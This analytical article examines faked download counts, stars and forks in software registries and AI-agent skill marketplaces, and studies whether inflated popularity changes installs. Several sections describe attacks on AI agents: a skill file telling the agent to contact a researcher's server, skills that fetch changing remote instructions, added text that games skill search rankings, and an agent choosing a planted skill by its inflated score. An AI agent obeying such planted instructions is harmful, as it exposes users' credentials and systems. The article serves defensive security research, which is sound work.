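Attackers on NuGet, the main registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, have inflated download counts by publishing many versions of a package and downloading them with scripts. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on a fake copy of Nethereum, a library for working with the cryptocurrency Ethereum, that had an identical-looking Cyrillic letter in place of one "e" in its name. The package showed 11.7 million downloads, although NuGet removed it four days after its upload. ReversingLabs (2025) linked it to a campaign of 14 packages, most of which stole cryptocurrency or the keys to it. In one listing from the campaign, the attackers had inflated the download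 counts of most versions but not the latest.

In January 2026, attackers apparently published some of their own tools on NuGet by mistake. ReversingLabs found three scripts that ran in sequence. The first copied the public details of a popular package, such as its icon, description and version numbers. The second used those details to publish a nearly empty package for each version of the original, then added a higher version number so the copy would look more up to date. The third downloaded the copy repeatedly, making the requests appear to come from different programs and addresses. In the earlier campaigns, the attackers had often added malware only after inflating the count.

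The following month, a fake version of Stripe's payment library showed more than 180,000 downloads. The attackers had spread them over 506 versions, which made the numbers less conspicuous. The fake library worked normally, but it sent a developer's Stripe access token to the attackers' database as soon as a program started to use it. Researchers could therefore compare the download count with a record of actual use. ReversingLabs' *Malicious NuGet package targets Stripe* reports that the database contained one test entry and no stolen tokens. Someone may have downloaded the library without running it, but there is no sign that any of the downloads led to a theft.

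### The fake Solidity extensions

In June 2025, a blockchain developer asked the security company Kaspersky for help after losing about $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Kaspersky traced the theft to a fake extension for the AI code editor Cursor. The extension claimed to highlight code in Solidity, a language for writing blockchain programs, but it only installed malware. The developer had found it in Open VSX, the registry Cursor uses for extensions.

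The fake extension showed 54,000 downloads and the real one 61,000, according to Securelist's *Code highlighting with Cursor AI for $500,000*. In a search for "solidity", the fake ranked fourth and the real one eighth. The developer chose the first result with a substantial number of downloads, so the fake only needed a count that looked normal for a working product. Kaspersky's *How installing a fake extension from Open VSX led to cryptocurrency theft* presumes that bots had inflated the 54,000, but it doesn't say how.

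The evidence of inflation is stronger for the attackers' next extension. They published it on July 3, the day after the first one was removed, and it soon showed about two million downloads. It had the same name as the real extension, and its publisher's name looked identical in Cursor because a capital I replaced a lowercase l. In Cursor's search results, the real extension ranked seventh with 61,000 downloads and the fake ranked eighth. A user comparing the two could easily have taken the fake's higher download count as proof that it was genuine.

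Researchers reported 35,800 downloads of Open VSX extensions carrying the GlassWorm malware. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, said in its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that this figure overstated the number of people affected because it included downloads generated by bots and by other tactics the attackers used to gain visibility.

### Errors in the counter

Download counts can also be too high when nobody is trying to cheat. Modrinth, which distributes modifications for the game Minecraft, found that it had over-counted about 15.4 percent of its downloads. Modrinth's *Correcting Inflated Download Counts due to Rate Limiting Issue* attributes the error to an oversight in how the site limited repeated requests, which led to certain files being downloaded repeatedly from specific countries.

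Counts can also jump when a registry changes how it counts downloads. crates.io, the package registry for the Rust programming language, used to count downloads on its own servers, so it missed mirrors that fetched files directly from its delivery network. In early 2024 it switched to counting from the network's logs. Bieniek (2024), in *crates.io*, explained that most packages' numbers rose as a result. The change was barely noticeable for the most popular packages but considerable for small ones. Anyone comparing a small package's downloads before and after the switch could have mistaken the mirrors' downloads for those of new users.

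People can exploit such errors once they find them, as researchers later did with ClawHub's download counter.

### Telling the causes apart

With scripted requests, the total depends on how long the attacker keeps the requests running, so even a package with one version can reach millions. With download pumping, it depends on how many versions the attacker publishes. Dividing downloads by versions therefore gives a first indication of the cause:

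| Package | Registry | Downloads shown | Versions | Downloads per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable's plainest test package | npm | – | – | 136 |
| ambar-src | npm | about 50,000 | 724 | about 70 |
| express-exp | npm | about 4.5 million in a week | 1 | about 4.5 million |
| Fake Stripe library | NuGet | over 180,000 | 506 | about 360 |

Mirrors and scanners could account for all of ambar-src's downloads but only a tiny fraction of express-exp's. The Stripe case is harder to judge from the ratio alone because Tenable measured only npm. However, the scripts ReversingLabs found suggest that the attackers sent many of the requests themselves.

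The ratio can't separate fake downloads from real ones. The security company Aikido studied previously unclaimed npm package names and treated downloads as real use if they were consistently above the usual noise for each release. This test is reasonable when nobody has a motive to promote the package, but express-exp would have passed it easily.

The causes also call for different fixes. A registry can exclude downloads by mirrors that identify themselves. PyPI Stats, which reports downloads of Python packages, does this in its breakdowns by version and operating system. An attacker's script can avoid such a filter by identifying itself as an ordinary installer. Counting each address once per day would make scripted inflation harder, because the attacker would need many addresses. It would also limit download pumping, but only if the rule applied to the whole package rather than to each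 version. A mirror that fetched ambar-src's first 428 versions on the same day would then have added one download instead of 428. An error in the counter is easier to fix, because the registry can correct it for every package at once. If the registry can identify the duplicates, it can also correct the old totals, as Modrinth set out to do.

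## Faked popularity in registries of agent tools

The download counts in the npm and NuGet cases included so much automated traffic that outsiders could rarely tell how many people had installed the malware. Two tests on ClawHub in early 2026 measured actual use more directly. In both, security researchers published a skill and faked its download count. Each skill contacted their server when it ran, so the researchers could compare the fake count with a record of actual use.

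### Jamieson O'Reilly's test

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, ran the first test when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot and its registry was called ClawdHub. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that catalogs attacks on AI systems, dates the test to January 26, 2026.

O'Reilly published a skill named "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. It was a harmless stand-in for a skill with a backdoor. MITRE's case study, *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, describes how O'Reilly put an instruction in a secondary file telling the agent to run a command that contacted his web server. When a user used the skill, the agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in the case study) read all the skill's files, asked the user for permission and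 ran the command. The user then saw a message that they had been harmlessly hacked.

O'Reilly told The Stack that ClawdHub did not limit the rate of requests or check for repeated downloads by the same person. His script raised the skill's download count above 4,000 (within an hour, according to MITRE), and the skill rose to first place on the site. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had run it, and O'Reilly then ended the experiment. Visitors to the site saw only the total count, which included about 250 fake downloads for each developer who ran the skill.

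The fake count could bring users to the skill, but other things also misled them. ClawdHub didn't display all of a skill's files, so it was hard for visitors to review a skill before downloading it. O'Reilly had also given his server a web address that resembled ClawdHub's, which made the agent's request for permission to run the command look routine. The command ran only because users approved that request, and O'Reilly told The Stack that people who see such requests over and over stop reading them.

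O'Reilly argues that nobody can check a skill just by reading its files, because the result depends on how a model interprets them. That may be true of subtler attacks, but his test doesn't show it, because anyone who opened the right file would have found an instruction to contact an unfamiliar server. He gave 404 Media more practical advice, which was to read what a popular skill does before installing it and to check who maintains it, when they last updated it and which files it includes.

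O'Reilly did not publish the same skill with an honest count as a control, so it is unclear how many of the 16 would have run it anyway. Some people might have tried a joke about Elon Musk wherever it appeared in the list. The figure of 16 is probably an estimate, since server logs record addresses rather than people.

Paul McCarty and the OpenSourceMalware team identified about 386 malicious skills that real attackers had put on the site at about the same time. Together they had just over 7,000 downloads, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec's *ClawdBot Security, Security Scorecards, Threat Framework for SDLC Infrastructure*. That is an average of 18 each, and some of those downloads probably came from bots. O'Reilly's skill had almost as many confirmed users in eight hours. The difference suggests that the inflated count helped, but the comparison is rough because the skills covered different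 subjects and people may have found them in different ways.

O'Reilly told 404 Media that he had submitted fixes to the project. The January proposal from the account orlyjamie to give downloads less prominence appears to be one of them.

### Silverfort's test

By March 2026, ClawHub had added both of the protections that O'Reilly had found missing. As Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes, ClawHub blocked any address or user that sent too many requests, and it counted each one at most once an hour for a given skill. (OpenClaw has since lengthened the hour to a day.)

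The second rule did far more than the first to make downloads harder to fake. OpenClaw's *API and trust* now gives the limit as 30 downloads a minute for each anonymous address. With that limit alone, one address could add 4,000 downloads in a little over two hours. The hourly rule reduced this to 24 a day, so faking 20,000 downloads would have taken one address more than two years, or about 830 addresses a single day.

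Such a rule works only if the registry can identify the true source of a request. OpenClaw now takes the source address from Cloudflare, the network that relays traffic to the site, which makes it harder for a script to be counted as a new visitor each time.

Silverfort, a company that sells identity security software, got around both protections on the normal download path. Its researchers read ClawHub's public code and found another function that raised the same counter. The developers had apparently written it for ClawHub's own servers but left it open to anyone on the internet, a type of fault called broken access control. The function required no login, set no limit on requests and did not check for duplicates.

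The fault was one function marked as public instead of internal. Silverfort links it to "vibe-coding", the practice of letting AI write most of a program. AI may have contributed, but a human programmer could have made the same mistake.

The researchers' test skill let an agent manage email and schedule meetings in Outlook. Its script included a function that looked like ordinary usage reporting but sent the user's name and domain name to Silverfort. ClawHub did not identify the skill as malicious. The researchers requested more than 20,000 downloads, and within minutes the skill topped the search results in its category. The title of Silverfort's report describes the flaw as a way to become the top skill on ClawHub, but the test skill ranked first only in its category.

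Over six days, Silverfort recorded about 3,900 executions of an email and calendar skill in more than 50 cities, including some at public companies. There may have been far fewer users, because an agent may run such a skill many times a day. The total could have come from about 3,900 copies that each ran once, or from 65 copies that each ran ten times a day.

The spread of cities suggests at least several dozen installations. Even that is uncertain, because a VPN can make one computer appear to be in several places, and security scanners may have run the skill automatically. Silverfort had collected names and domains, so it could probably have estimated the number of distinct users, but it published only the number of executions.

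Like O'Reilly, Silverfort had no control group. Many people want an agent to handle their Outlook mail, and some would have found the skill without the fake downloads. The fake downloads also changed both the download count beside the skill and its position in the results. Some users may have trusted the count, while others may have taken the first result without looking at the count.

Silverfort reported the flaw on March 16, and the OpenClaw team fixed it within 24 hours. Silverfort recommends its own plugin, ClawNet, which asks the agent's language model to review each skill before installation. Silverfort doesn't report trying ClawNet on the Outlook skill, so the test provides no evidence that the plugin would have stopped it.

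### The agent's choice

The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub and compared the results by name, summary and score. It picked the researchers' skill and explained that it had the highest score.

ClawHub calculated the score partly from downloads, so the fake downloads could influence the agent even if it never saw the download count. Telling an agent to ignore popularity would not have been enough unless the agent also had information about how much the downloads had raised the score. A person looking at the website could at least see the download count and decide how much to trust it.

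This is weak evidence about how agents generally choose. Silverfort describes one request and doesn't report how often the agent would make the same choice. The researchers didn't repeat the search with the skill's original count. An Outlook skill closely matched the request, which would also have raised its score. The agent's explanation fits how the software works, but language models can give plausible reasons that did not determine their choices.

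If agents do choose this way, an attacker gains more by misleading an agent than by misleading a person, because an OpenClaw agent can find and install a skill without human involvement. Silverfort's total of 3,900 executions doesn't show how many happened because an agent chose the skill.

### Fake forks and contributors

Many MCP servers are distributed through GitHub, where visitors also see a project's forks and contributors, and attackers can fake both. In February 2026, Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* described a malicious copy of a server that gives AI assistants access to data from the Oura Ring, a health tracker. Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, had created the real server 11 months earlier.

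Straiker, an AI security company, attributes the malicious copy to SmartLoader, a malware operation that previously targeted people looking for pirated software. About three months before the report, one GitHub account made a clean fork of Korbak's server, and four other accounts forked that fork. About a month later, a new account published a version with malware. Its contributor list included the earlier accounts but not Korbak.

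The attackers then submitted this version to MCP directories, including MCP Market, where it appeared among genuine servers. The source code matched the original, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. The release that users downloaded contained an extra file that installed StealC, malware that steals browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and developers' access keys.

The attackers needed very few accounts for this, because five contributors look normal for a small project, while five stars would do little to make it look popular. Straiker writes that the attackers spent months building credibility before they released the malware, but the dates it gives are only about one month apart.

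It is less clear who controlled the accounts. Straiker considers at least five of them fake because they were new, behaved similarly and made changes at about the same time. It also treats Korbak's absence from the contributor list as proof of a coordinated operation. But real users also fork useful servers, and copying code into a new repository without its history removes the original author from the contributor list. Git, the version control software behind GitHub, also lets a person record a change under someone else's name and email address, so some of the accounts could belong to people who had no part in the attack. In that case the contributor list would be an even weaker trust signal, because an attacker could fill it without controlling any of the accounts.

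Straiker says the campaign exposed thousands of developers, but it gives no number of installations, and we don't know how many people the campaign persuaded. The case is good evidence that attackers now fake this kind of credibility for MCP servers and that at least one directory accepted the result.

Forks can also keep malware available after GitHub removes the account that first published it. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports on an attacker who had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills since July. The original account was gone by November 26, but the company AIR Security still found 487 public repositories containing the malware, 413 of them forks. Some of the people who made them may have been victims who thought they were copying a useful skill.

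Another 20 of the repositories belonged to real developers, and the attacker had added the malware with a stolen GitHub token. The malware got the stars, contributors and history each repository already had, so the attacker didn't need to fake them. The attacker's other skills also gained some credibility from the originals, since a visitor who knew the original might assume that an "improved" version was at least as good. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

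A listing in a well-known marketplace can also be a trust signal. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describes a June 2026 test in which a security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces and then advertised it. The skill directed agents to a web address for further instructions, and the firm changed the content there after the skill had passed the marketplaces' checks. Hoppe found the submission and its review on GitHub, but other parts of the story rest on the account of the firm, which sells security products.

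Even a record of contributions can mislead. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainer Vincent Koc describes people duplicating other contributors' pull requests (proposed code changes). If a project accepts the duplicate, the copier's record includes someone else's work.

### Why young registries are exposed

When O'Reilly ran his test, Clawdbot had a large audience but its registry was still small. The project had 83,000 GitHub stars when The Stack reported on the test. On January 25, the day before the test, the community list *Awesome Clawdbot Skills* (2026) contained just over 565 skills from ClawdHub. With so few skills, and most of them new, a little over 4,000 downloads were enough for first place.

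Rotifer, which scans ClawHub's 50 most popular skills, later found that the top one had 311,000 downloads, almost 80 times as many as O'Reilly had needed to reach first place in January, using one script for an hour. ClawHub now counts only one download per address per day, so someone with 10,000 addresses would need about a month to reach 311,000.

A registry's fast growth can also hide an attack. A skill that gains thousands of downloads in a day would stand out in a registry where totals barely change, but on ClawHub in January it could easily have passed for a skill that had just become popular.

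Pluto Security's *Clawing Out* notes that ClawHub also had no review process at the time and did not scan the code of new skills. When researchers told OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, about the malicious skills, he replied, in tl;dr sec's paraphrase, that he had no team to vet uploads and that users should use their brains. His resources were indeed limited, since Clawdbot was a free hobby project less than three months old.

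Many users apparently weren't checking either. The 386 skills had collected thousands of downloads. The researchers who found them wrote that many of the malicious instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, where a quick look would have exposed them.

New registries also lack familiar names that users could rely on instead of popularity numbers. Clawdbot became Moltbot in late January and OpenClaw soon afterward. O'Reilly told The Stack that within hours of a name change, attackers took over the old account names and started impersonating the project. A newcomer would have struggled to tell which publishers were genuine but could easily compare download counts. Pluto Security says that people in young ecosystems rely heavily on downloads, stars and a credible owner.

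Finally, new counters have had little testing against people trying to cheat. ClawHub's download counter had a serious flaw in January and another in March, and the second survived the changes meant to prevent fake downloads. Publishing the code helped Silverfort find the second flaw, and could have helped an attacker find it too.

Some of these weaknesses fade as a registry ages, but age alone doesn't make it safe. npm still counts every file it delivers, and by August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* was reporting 1.7 million downloads for a single family of malicious skills. Silverfort's skill also only had to beat the others in its category, not the whole site. A category for an unusual task may have just a handful of skills with a few dozen downloads each. Even a large, established registry has many such categories, where a small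 number of fake downloads can put a skill first.

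## Whether inflated counts change what people install

A fake count helps an attacker only if somebody acts on it, and developers say they look at such numbers. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, emailed the latest person to star each of 4,370 popular GitHub repositories and asked whether they considered stars before using or contributing to a project. Of the 777 who answered, 73 percent said yes and 23 percent said no. About 19 percent said stars influenced them strongly. Everyone in the sample had recently starred something, so they may care about stars more than most developers do.

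One respondent called stars the best metric "at a glance for whether a package is production ready". Another noticed only "orders of magnitude (hundreds vs thousands vs tens of thousands)". Yet many of the same people had starred repositories for reasons that are weak evidence of quality. When asked about the repository they had just starred, 51 percent said they wanted to find it again later, and only 37 percent mentioned having used it.

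Popularity looks less important in a survey that asked about many factors at once. Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, interviewed 16 developers and then had 115 others rate 26 factors in choosing a library. Thirty percent rated popularity as highly influential, 59 percent said it had low or moderate influence, and 10 percent said it had none. Maturity and stability scored highest, with 62 percent rating them highly influential, compared with only 39 percent for security.

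The 30 percent figure may understate the role of counts, because developers also use them to judge other factors. One interviewee took a large number of dependent packages as a sign that a library was stable, and a respondent to Borges and Valente found a considerable number of stars reassuring for the same reason.

But people don't always know what influences them, so a better test is to raise some counts at random and see whether more people install those packages. Lucas Shen, Gaurav Sood and Daniel Weitzel did this twice in 2023 and published the results in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*.

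### Extra stars for new Python packages

The researchers found 622 packages that had joined PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub repository. They randomly chose 100 of these to receive extra stars. Twenty GitHub users, including the researchers, starred the 100 repositories over about ten days starting on May 12. The researchers also bought 50 stars for each of 25 repositories picked at random from the 100. The bought stars came from accounts about three weeks old.

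By May 21, the median repository in the control group still had no stars. The median was 20 stars among the 75 repositories without bought stars and 69 among the 25 with them.

The researchers followed downloads until the end of October, excluding known mirrors and other bots. They compared medians because a few packages had very large totals. Google's firebase-functions, one of the 25 packages with bought stars, had 525,229 downloads by the end of the study. Google had announced Python support for the service behind it two days before the first stars arrived. An average that included this package could have made the bought stars look very effective.

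| Date in 2023 | Median downloads, control group | Difference with about 20 added stars (95% interval) | Difference with about 69 added stars (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 20 | 44 | +4 (−13 to 21) | +5 (−42 to 52) |
| August 20 | 65 | +14 (−13 to 41) | −2 (−52 to 48) |
| October 20 | 84 | +13 (−35 to 61) | +10 (−50 to 70) |

None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero, but with only 25 packages, the intervals are too wide to rule out a large effect. In June, the data were compatible with the bought stars having more than doubled the median package's downloads, from 44 to 96.

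The extra stars had no detectable effect on forks, pull requests or issues either, and they didn't attract more stars. However, the experiment was far too small to detect a gain of a few percent like the one in the regression by He and colleagues.

The researchers also bought few stars for each repository. The fake star campaigns that StarScout found averaged about 205 suspected fake stars per repository, and a developer who notices only hundreds or thousands of stars would have overlooked 69. The median in that group later fell from about 70 to 22, apparently because GitHub removed the bought stars. The researchers kept the number of bought stars low for ethical reasons, because the packages' maintainers had not agreed to take part. They also wanted to keep the repositories off GitHub's trending page, so that any effect would come from people seeing the star count.

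### Extra downloads that few people could see

In the second, much larger experiment, the researchers drew 50,000 random packages from PyPI, kept the 23,965 with at least five human downloads, and assigned 4,823 of them to treatment. Between June 3 and June 8, 2023, a script downloaded each treated package 100 times. The median download total rose from about 20 to about 100.

The gap in downloads between treated and untreated packages was 75 after a month and stayed between 72 and 75 for the next three months. It would have kept growing if the higher totals had attracted real users. (The gap should have been about 100 if the script had worked every time, so some of its downloads apparently failed or went uncounted.) The estimated effect on further growth was zero, with a 95 percent interval from −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day. The upper limit amounts to about 15 downloads over the 145 days of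 follow-up.

In the preprint of *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, treated packages got 0.2 fewer downloads a day than untreated ones. That difference disappeared in the published version, which covered a longer period.

This is strong evidence about the median package but not about the mean. The interval for the mean runs from 2,513 fewer downloads a day to 4,211 more, because a few very popular packages dominate it. If the fake downloads had helped only a few packages a great deal, the median would not have moved and the mean would have been too noisy to show the effect. That might be enough for an attacker, since getting a single company to install the malware can be worth the effort.

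A more basic problem is that PyPI's pages don't show download counts. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the counts are inaccurate, partly because people try to inflate them. They also change too often for pages that PyPI caches heavily, and a high count doesn't mean a project is good.

PyPI's download counts disappeared years before the experiment. Stufft (2013) announced in *PyPI Download Counts* that he had removed them. They seem to have returned for a while, because PyPI's statistics stopped working in February 2016, according to the documentation of pypi-download-stats (2016), a tool for charting downloads. People who want a package's count have to look elsewhere, for instance in a public database or pepy's *The Python download index*.

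Most people who chose among these packages in 2023 therefore probably never saw the inflated download counts, so we would expect the same result even if displayed counts were very persuasive. The stars in the first experiment were visible, but that experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Together, the two experiments show that adding a modest number of fake stars or downloads does not reliably attract many new users to an obscure package. They don't show how many people a large, prominently displayed count would persuade.

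Both experiments also predate MCP servers and agent skills. They measured how people chose Python packages at a time when AI agents rarely chose packages.

### Experiments with songs and comments

Popularity counts have changed people's choices in other settings. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the song and band names, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero.

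The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so a high count did not give a song a better position. In the second, participants who saw the counts got a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

The counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so in both versions, but the effect was larger with the sorted list. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give the figures as Gini coefficients, which are 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approach 1 when a single song has nearly all of them:

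| Version | Without counts | With counts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| List sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The first row shows that a count can influence people without improving a song's position. The larger increase in the second row suggests that position matters too, although the change from a grid to a list may account for part of that increase.

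The counts in these experiments were genuine. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' displayed popularity, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Krumme and colleagues also reanalyzed the original data to find out which decision the counts had influenced. A participant first had to choose a song to listen to and then decide whether to download it. In their model, the chance that a participant tries song *i* is:

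P(try i) = V_i (αA_i + D_i) / the sum of V_j (αA_j + D_j) over all songs j

Here V is the advantage of the song's position on the screen, A is the appeal of its title, D is its current number of downloads, and α determines how much appeal matters relative to downloads. The model fitted best with α at 900 for the grid and 200 for the sorted list, so each download had more influence in the list. Download counts affected which songs people listened to, but once someone had listened to a song, the chance that they downloaded it depended only on the song's quality.

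That is reassuring for music, because trying a bad song takes a few minutes, but trying a malicious tool can be enough to do the damage. A user who reads a skill's files before installing it can still reject it at the second step, as the listeners did with bad songs, but a user who installs it to see whether it is any good doesn't have that protection.

Even one unearned upvote can raise later ratings in some settings. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment with more than 100,000 comments on a social news site. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes how they randomly gave new comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The upvote made positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. Readers added to these upvotes but tended to correct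 the downvotes.

MIT News reports that the upvotes had this effect on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about IT, economics, fun or general news. Shen and colleagues see the IT result as support for their own. They draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people rely less on cues such as popularity when they are able and motivated to judge something on its merits. Developers have a reason to judge a package carefully, since they have to deal with the broken software if they pick a bad one, and they can read the documentation and the project's history before deciding.

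This explanation is plausible, but the comment experiment supports it only weakly. The upvotes had no such effect on "fun" stories either, and readers of those presumably weren't experts weighing the evidence carefully. Rating a comment also takes one click, while adding a package to a project can have consequences for years.

Shen and colleagues tested the idea in their own data. If it were right, stars should have mattered more for packages that are harder to judge, such as those with large repositories. They found no such difference, but estimate that they would have needed a sample about 16 times larger to detect one reliably.

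### Persuasion and placement

The field experiments found no effect, while the fake downloads on ClawHub came before thousands of executions of Silverfort's test skill. The two results are easier to reconcile if we separate two ways in which a count can lead to installs:

installs = people who see the listing × share of them who install the tool

A higher count can persuade a larger share of visitors to install a tool. It can also improve the tool's placement in search results or rankings, so more people see it. The star experiment tested almost only the first effect, because the researchers kept the repositories from trending. In the download experiment, the researchers considered 100 downloads per package unlikely to affect rankings.

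Persuasion can't add many installs when few people see a listing. Suppose ten people look at an obscure package and two install it. If extra stars double that share, the package gains two installs, too few to distinguish from noise in the field experiments. Now suppose fake downloads put a skill at the top of a page that 5,000 people see. Even if the count persuades nobody and only 5 percent install the skill, it gets 250 installs. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same weak effect on each visitor could fit both results.

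On ClawHub, fake downloads could raise a tool's position in search results because the ranking used download counts. The music data are independent evidence that position alone matters. Songs at the top of the list got more listens than songs halfway down, even among participants who saw no counts and were shown the songs in random order.

Placement is probably the main reason for the different results, but the ClawHub tests can't confirm it because they had no control group and changed the count and placement together. The results may also differ because one ClawHub skill received more than 20,000 fake downloads, compared with 100 for each Python package, and because ClawHub displayed the count beside the skill, while PyPI didn't display one.

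The theft through the fake Solidity extension suggests that download counts and search position can together influence what people install. The victim took the first search result with a substantial number of downloads, so the fake needed both a good position and a believable count.

A registry could separate the effect of displayed counts from the effect of list position by showing visitors the same harmless tools and varying the counts and the order independently. Shen and colleagues suggest a similar test with pairs of equivalent safe packages that differ only in their displayed numbers. The results would affect what registries should change. Hiding a count, as PyPI does, prevents it from influencing visitors directly, but a hidden count can still move a malicious tool up the search results if the registry uses it for ranking.

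## How search rankings and AI agents use popularity

When a language model chooses among tools already connected to it, it normally sees no star or download count. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, note that MCP and similar interfaces show the model only a tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. Popularity can still influence an agent's choice in four ways:

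- A registry sorts its search results partly by popularity, so the agent sees popular tools first and may never see the others.
- The search results include a count, or a score that depends on one.
- The agent has written instructions to prefer popular tools.
- A publisher claims in the tool's own description that many people use it.

An attacker has to inflate a counter to exploit the search order, a displayed score or a written instruction, but can claim popularity in a description by writing a single sentence.

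### Downloads in the search ranking

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested a ranking formula modeled on ClawHub's:

score = word match + vector match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The word match gives a skill a higher score if its text contains the search words. For the vector match, an embedding model converts the search and the skill's text into lists of numbers, which are compared for similarity, so a search for "email" can find a skill that mentions "inbox" but not "email". ClawHub's live formula may differ from this one.

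With natural logarithms, downloads add the following amounts to the score:

| Downloads | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 515 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 |
| 311,000 | 1.01 |

These amounts are large if the vector match is a cosine similarity, as in the paper's other tests, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. But the first few hundred downloads bring most of the benefit. A skill with 100 downloads gets nearly half as much as one with 20,000, and going from 515 to 20,000 adds only 0.29. A different logarithm base would change all the amounts by the same factor, leaving the proportions the same.

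The logarithm stops a few very popular skills from dominating every search, but it also makes a small number of fake downloads worthwhile. ClawHub counts one download per address per day, so someone with 100 addresses would need 200 days to fake 20,000 downloads. The first day would bring nearly half the benefit.

Saha and colleagues tested whether an attacker could raise a skill's rank by adding text to its SKILL.md file, without faking any downloads. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, 20 each for email, travel, tax, health and prompts, and added about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to each. A small language model proposed the tokens one at a time, and a search program kept those that made the file most similar to a query such as "travel". The string added to one travel skill began "Translate Travel Navigator Language Skills Quiz".

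With an OpenAI embedding model and no popularity term, the altered skill scored higher than its original in 86 percent of cases, and the score rose by an average of 16 percent. When the researchers ranked each altered skill against the top 20 skills in its category, 80 percent reached the top ten. A skill placed at random would do so about half the time.

They then added the word match and the popularity term. In one test, they gave each altered skill 579 downloads, the average of 3,000 random ClawHub skills, and it beat the baseline 74 percent of the time. In a harder test, the altered skills started with no downloads and competed with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. The altered skills won 94 percent of the time at launch but only 40 percent after an hour, when the new skills had started to collect downloads.

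Under this formula, a few downloads can cancel the advantage gained from added text. Suppose a skill's vector match is 0.40 and the added text raises it by 16 percent, or about 0.06. Two downloads add 0.09 to the original's score, enough to put it ahead of an altered copy that has none. The popularity term therefore gives some protection against this kind of text, but an attacker who can also fake two downloads gets the advantage back.

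### Scores and ratings in the search results

A score that combines text match and downloads, like the one the OpenClaw agent cited in Silverfort's test, can favor the worse match. For example, a skill with a text match of 0.90 and 100 real downloads would score 1.27, while one with a text match of 0.60 and 20,000 fake downloads would score 1.39. An agent that picks the higher score would choose the second skill.

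Studies of shopping agents come closer than most experiments on tools to testing how displayed numbers affect agents. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Cherep and colleagues in which prices, ratings and nudges influenced web-shopping agents' choices. Agents might not treat download counts the same way as ratings, because a rating usually reflects how satisfied buyers were and a download count shows only that somebody fetched a file. The paper also cites a study by Allouah and colleagues, which found that shopping agents favor certain positions on the page and penalize products with a "sponsored" tag.

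### Instructions to prefer popular tools

Some agents look for tools using a skill written for that purpose. The best known is Vercel's *find-skills*, which helps an agent find and install other skills. One directory listed 3,211,855 installs for it. That count doesn't measure how many agents use the skill or follow its instructions, but few skills are installed on so many machines.

Under the instructions, the agent checks the skills.sh leaderboard first and runs a search only if it finds nothing suitable there. When a Hacker News reader asked how the leaderboard ranks skills, andrewqu, one of the tool's developers, said Vercel's own skills were popular because the company had launched the install command together with its React skill. Because the agent starts with the leaderboard, those skills also have an advantage when it looks for a skill.

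Next, the agent has to check a skill's quality before recommending it. The copy of the instructions on Claude Marketplaces gives this rule for installs: "Prefer skills with 1K+ installs. Be cautious with anything under 100." The agent should also be skeptical of skills from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, and should trust official sources such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Vercel more than unknown authors.

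These checks are better than recommending the first search result. The 386 or so malicious skills found on ClawHub in early 2026 had just over 7,000 downloads between them, so at most about 70 could have had 100 or more. An agent with a similar rule for ClawHub downloads would have been cautious about the rest.

However, attackers can read the thresholds. In 2024, the cheapest star seller charged $10 for its minimum order of 100 stars, exactly enough to pass the star check. Installs on skills.sh need no login, so if Vercel didn't filter them out, 50 machines sending one request an hour could produce 1,000 installs in 20 hours. The source check is harder to pass, but it is only a guide to which publishers deserve more trust and doesn't exclude unknown authors.

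The thresholds can also give different results for skills with much the same content. skills.sh's *Find Skills* shows one copy with 3,900 installs, in a repository with 86,000 stars. Another copy on skills.sh has 46 installs and one star. Both open with the same text, but an agent following the rules would accept the first and distrust the second. The 86,000 stars belong to the whole repository, so a new skill added there would immediately pass the star check.

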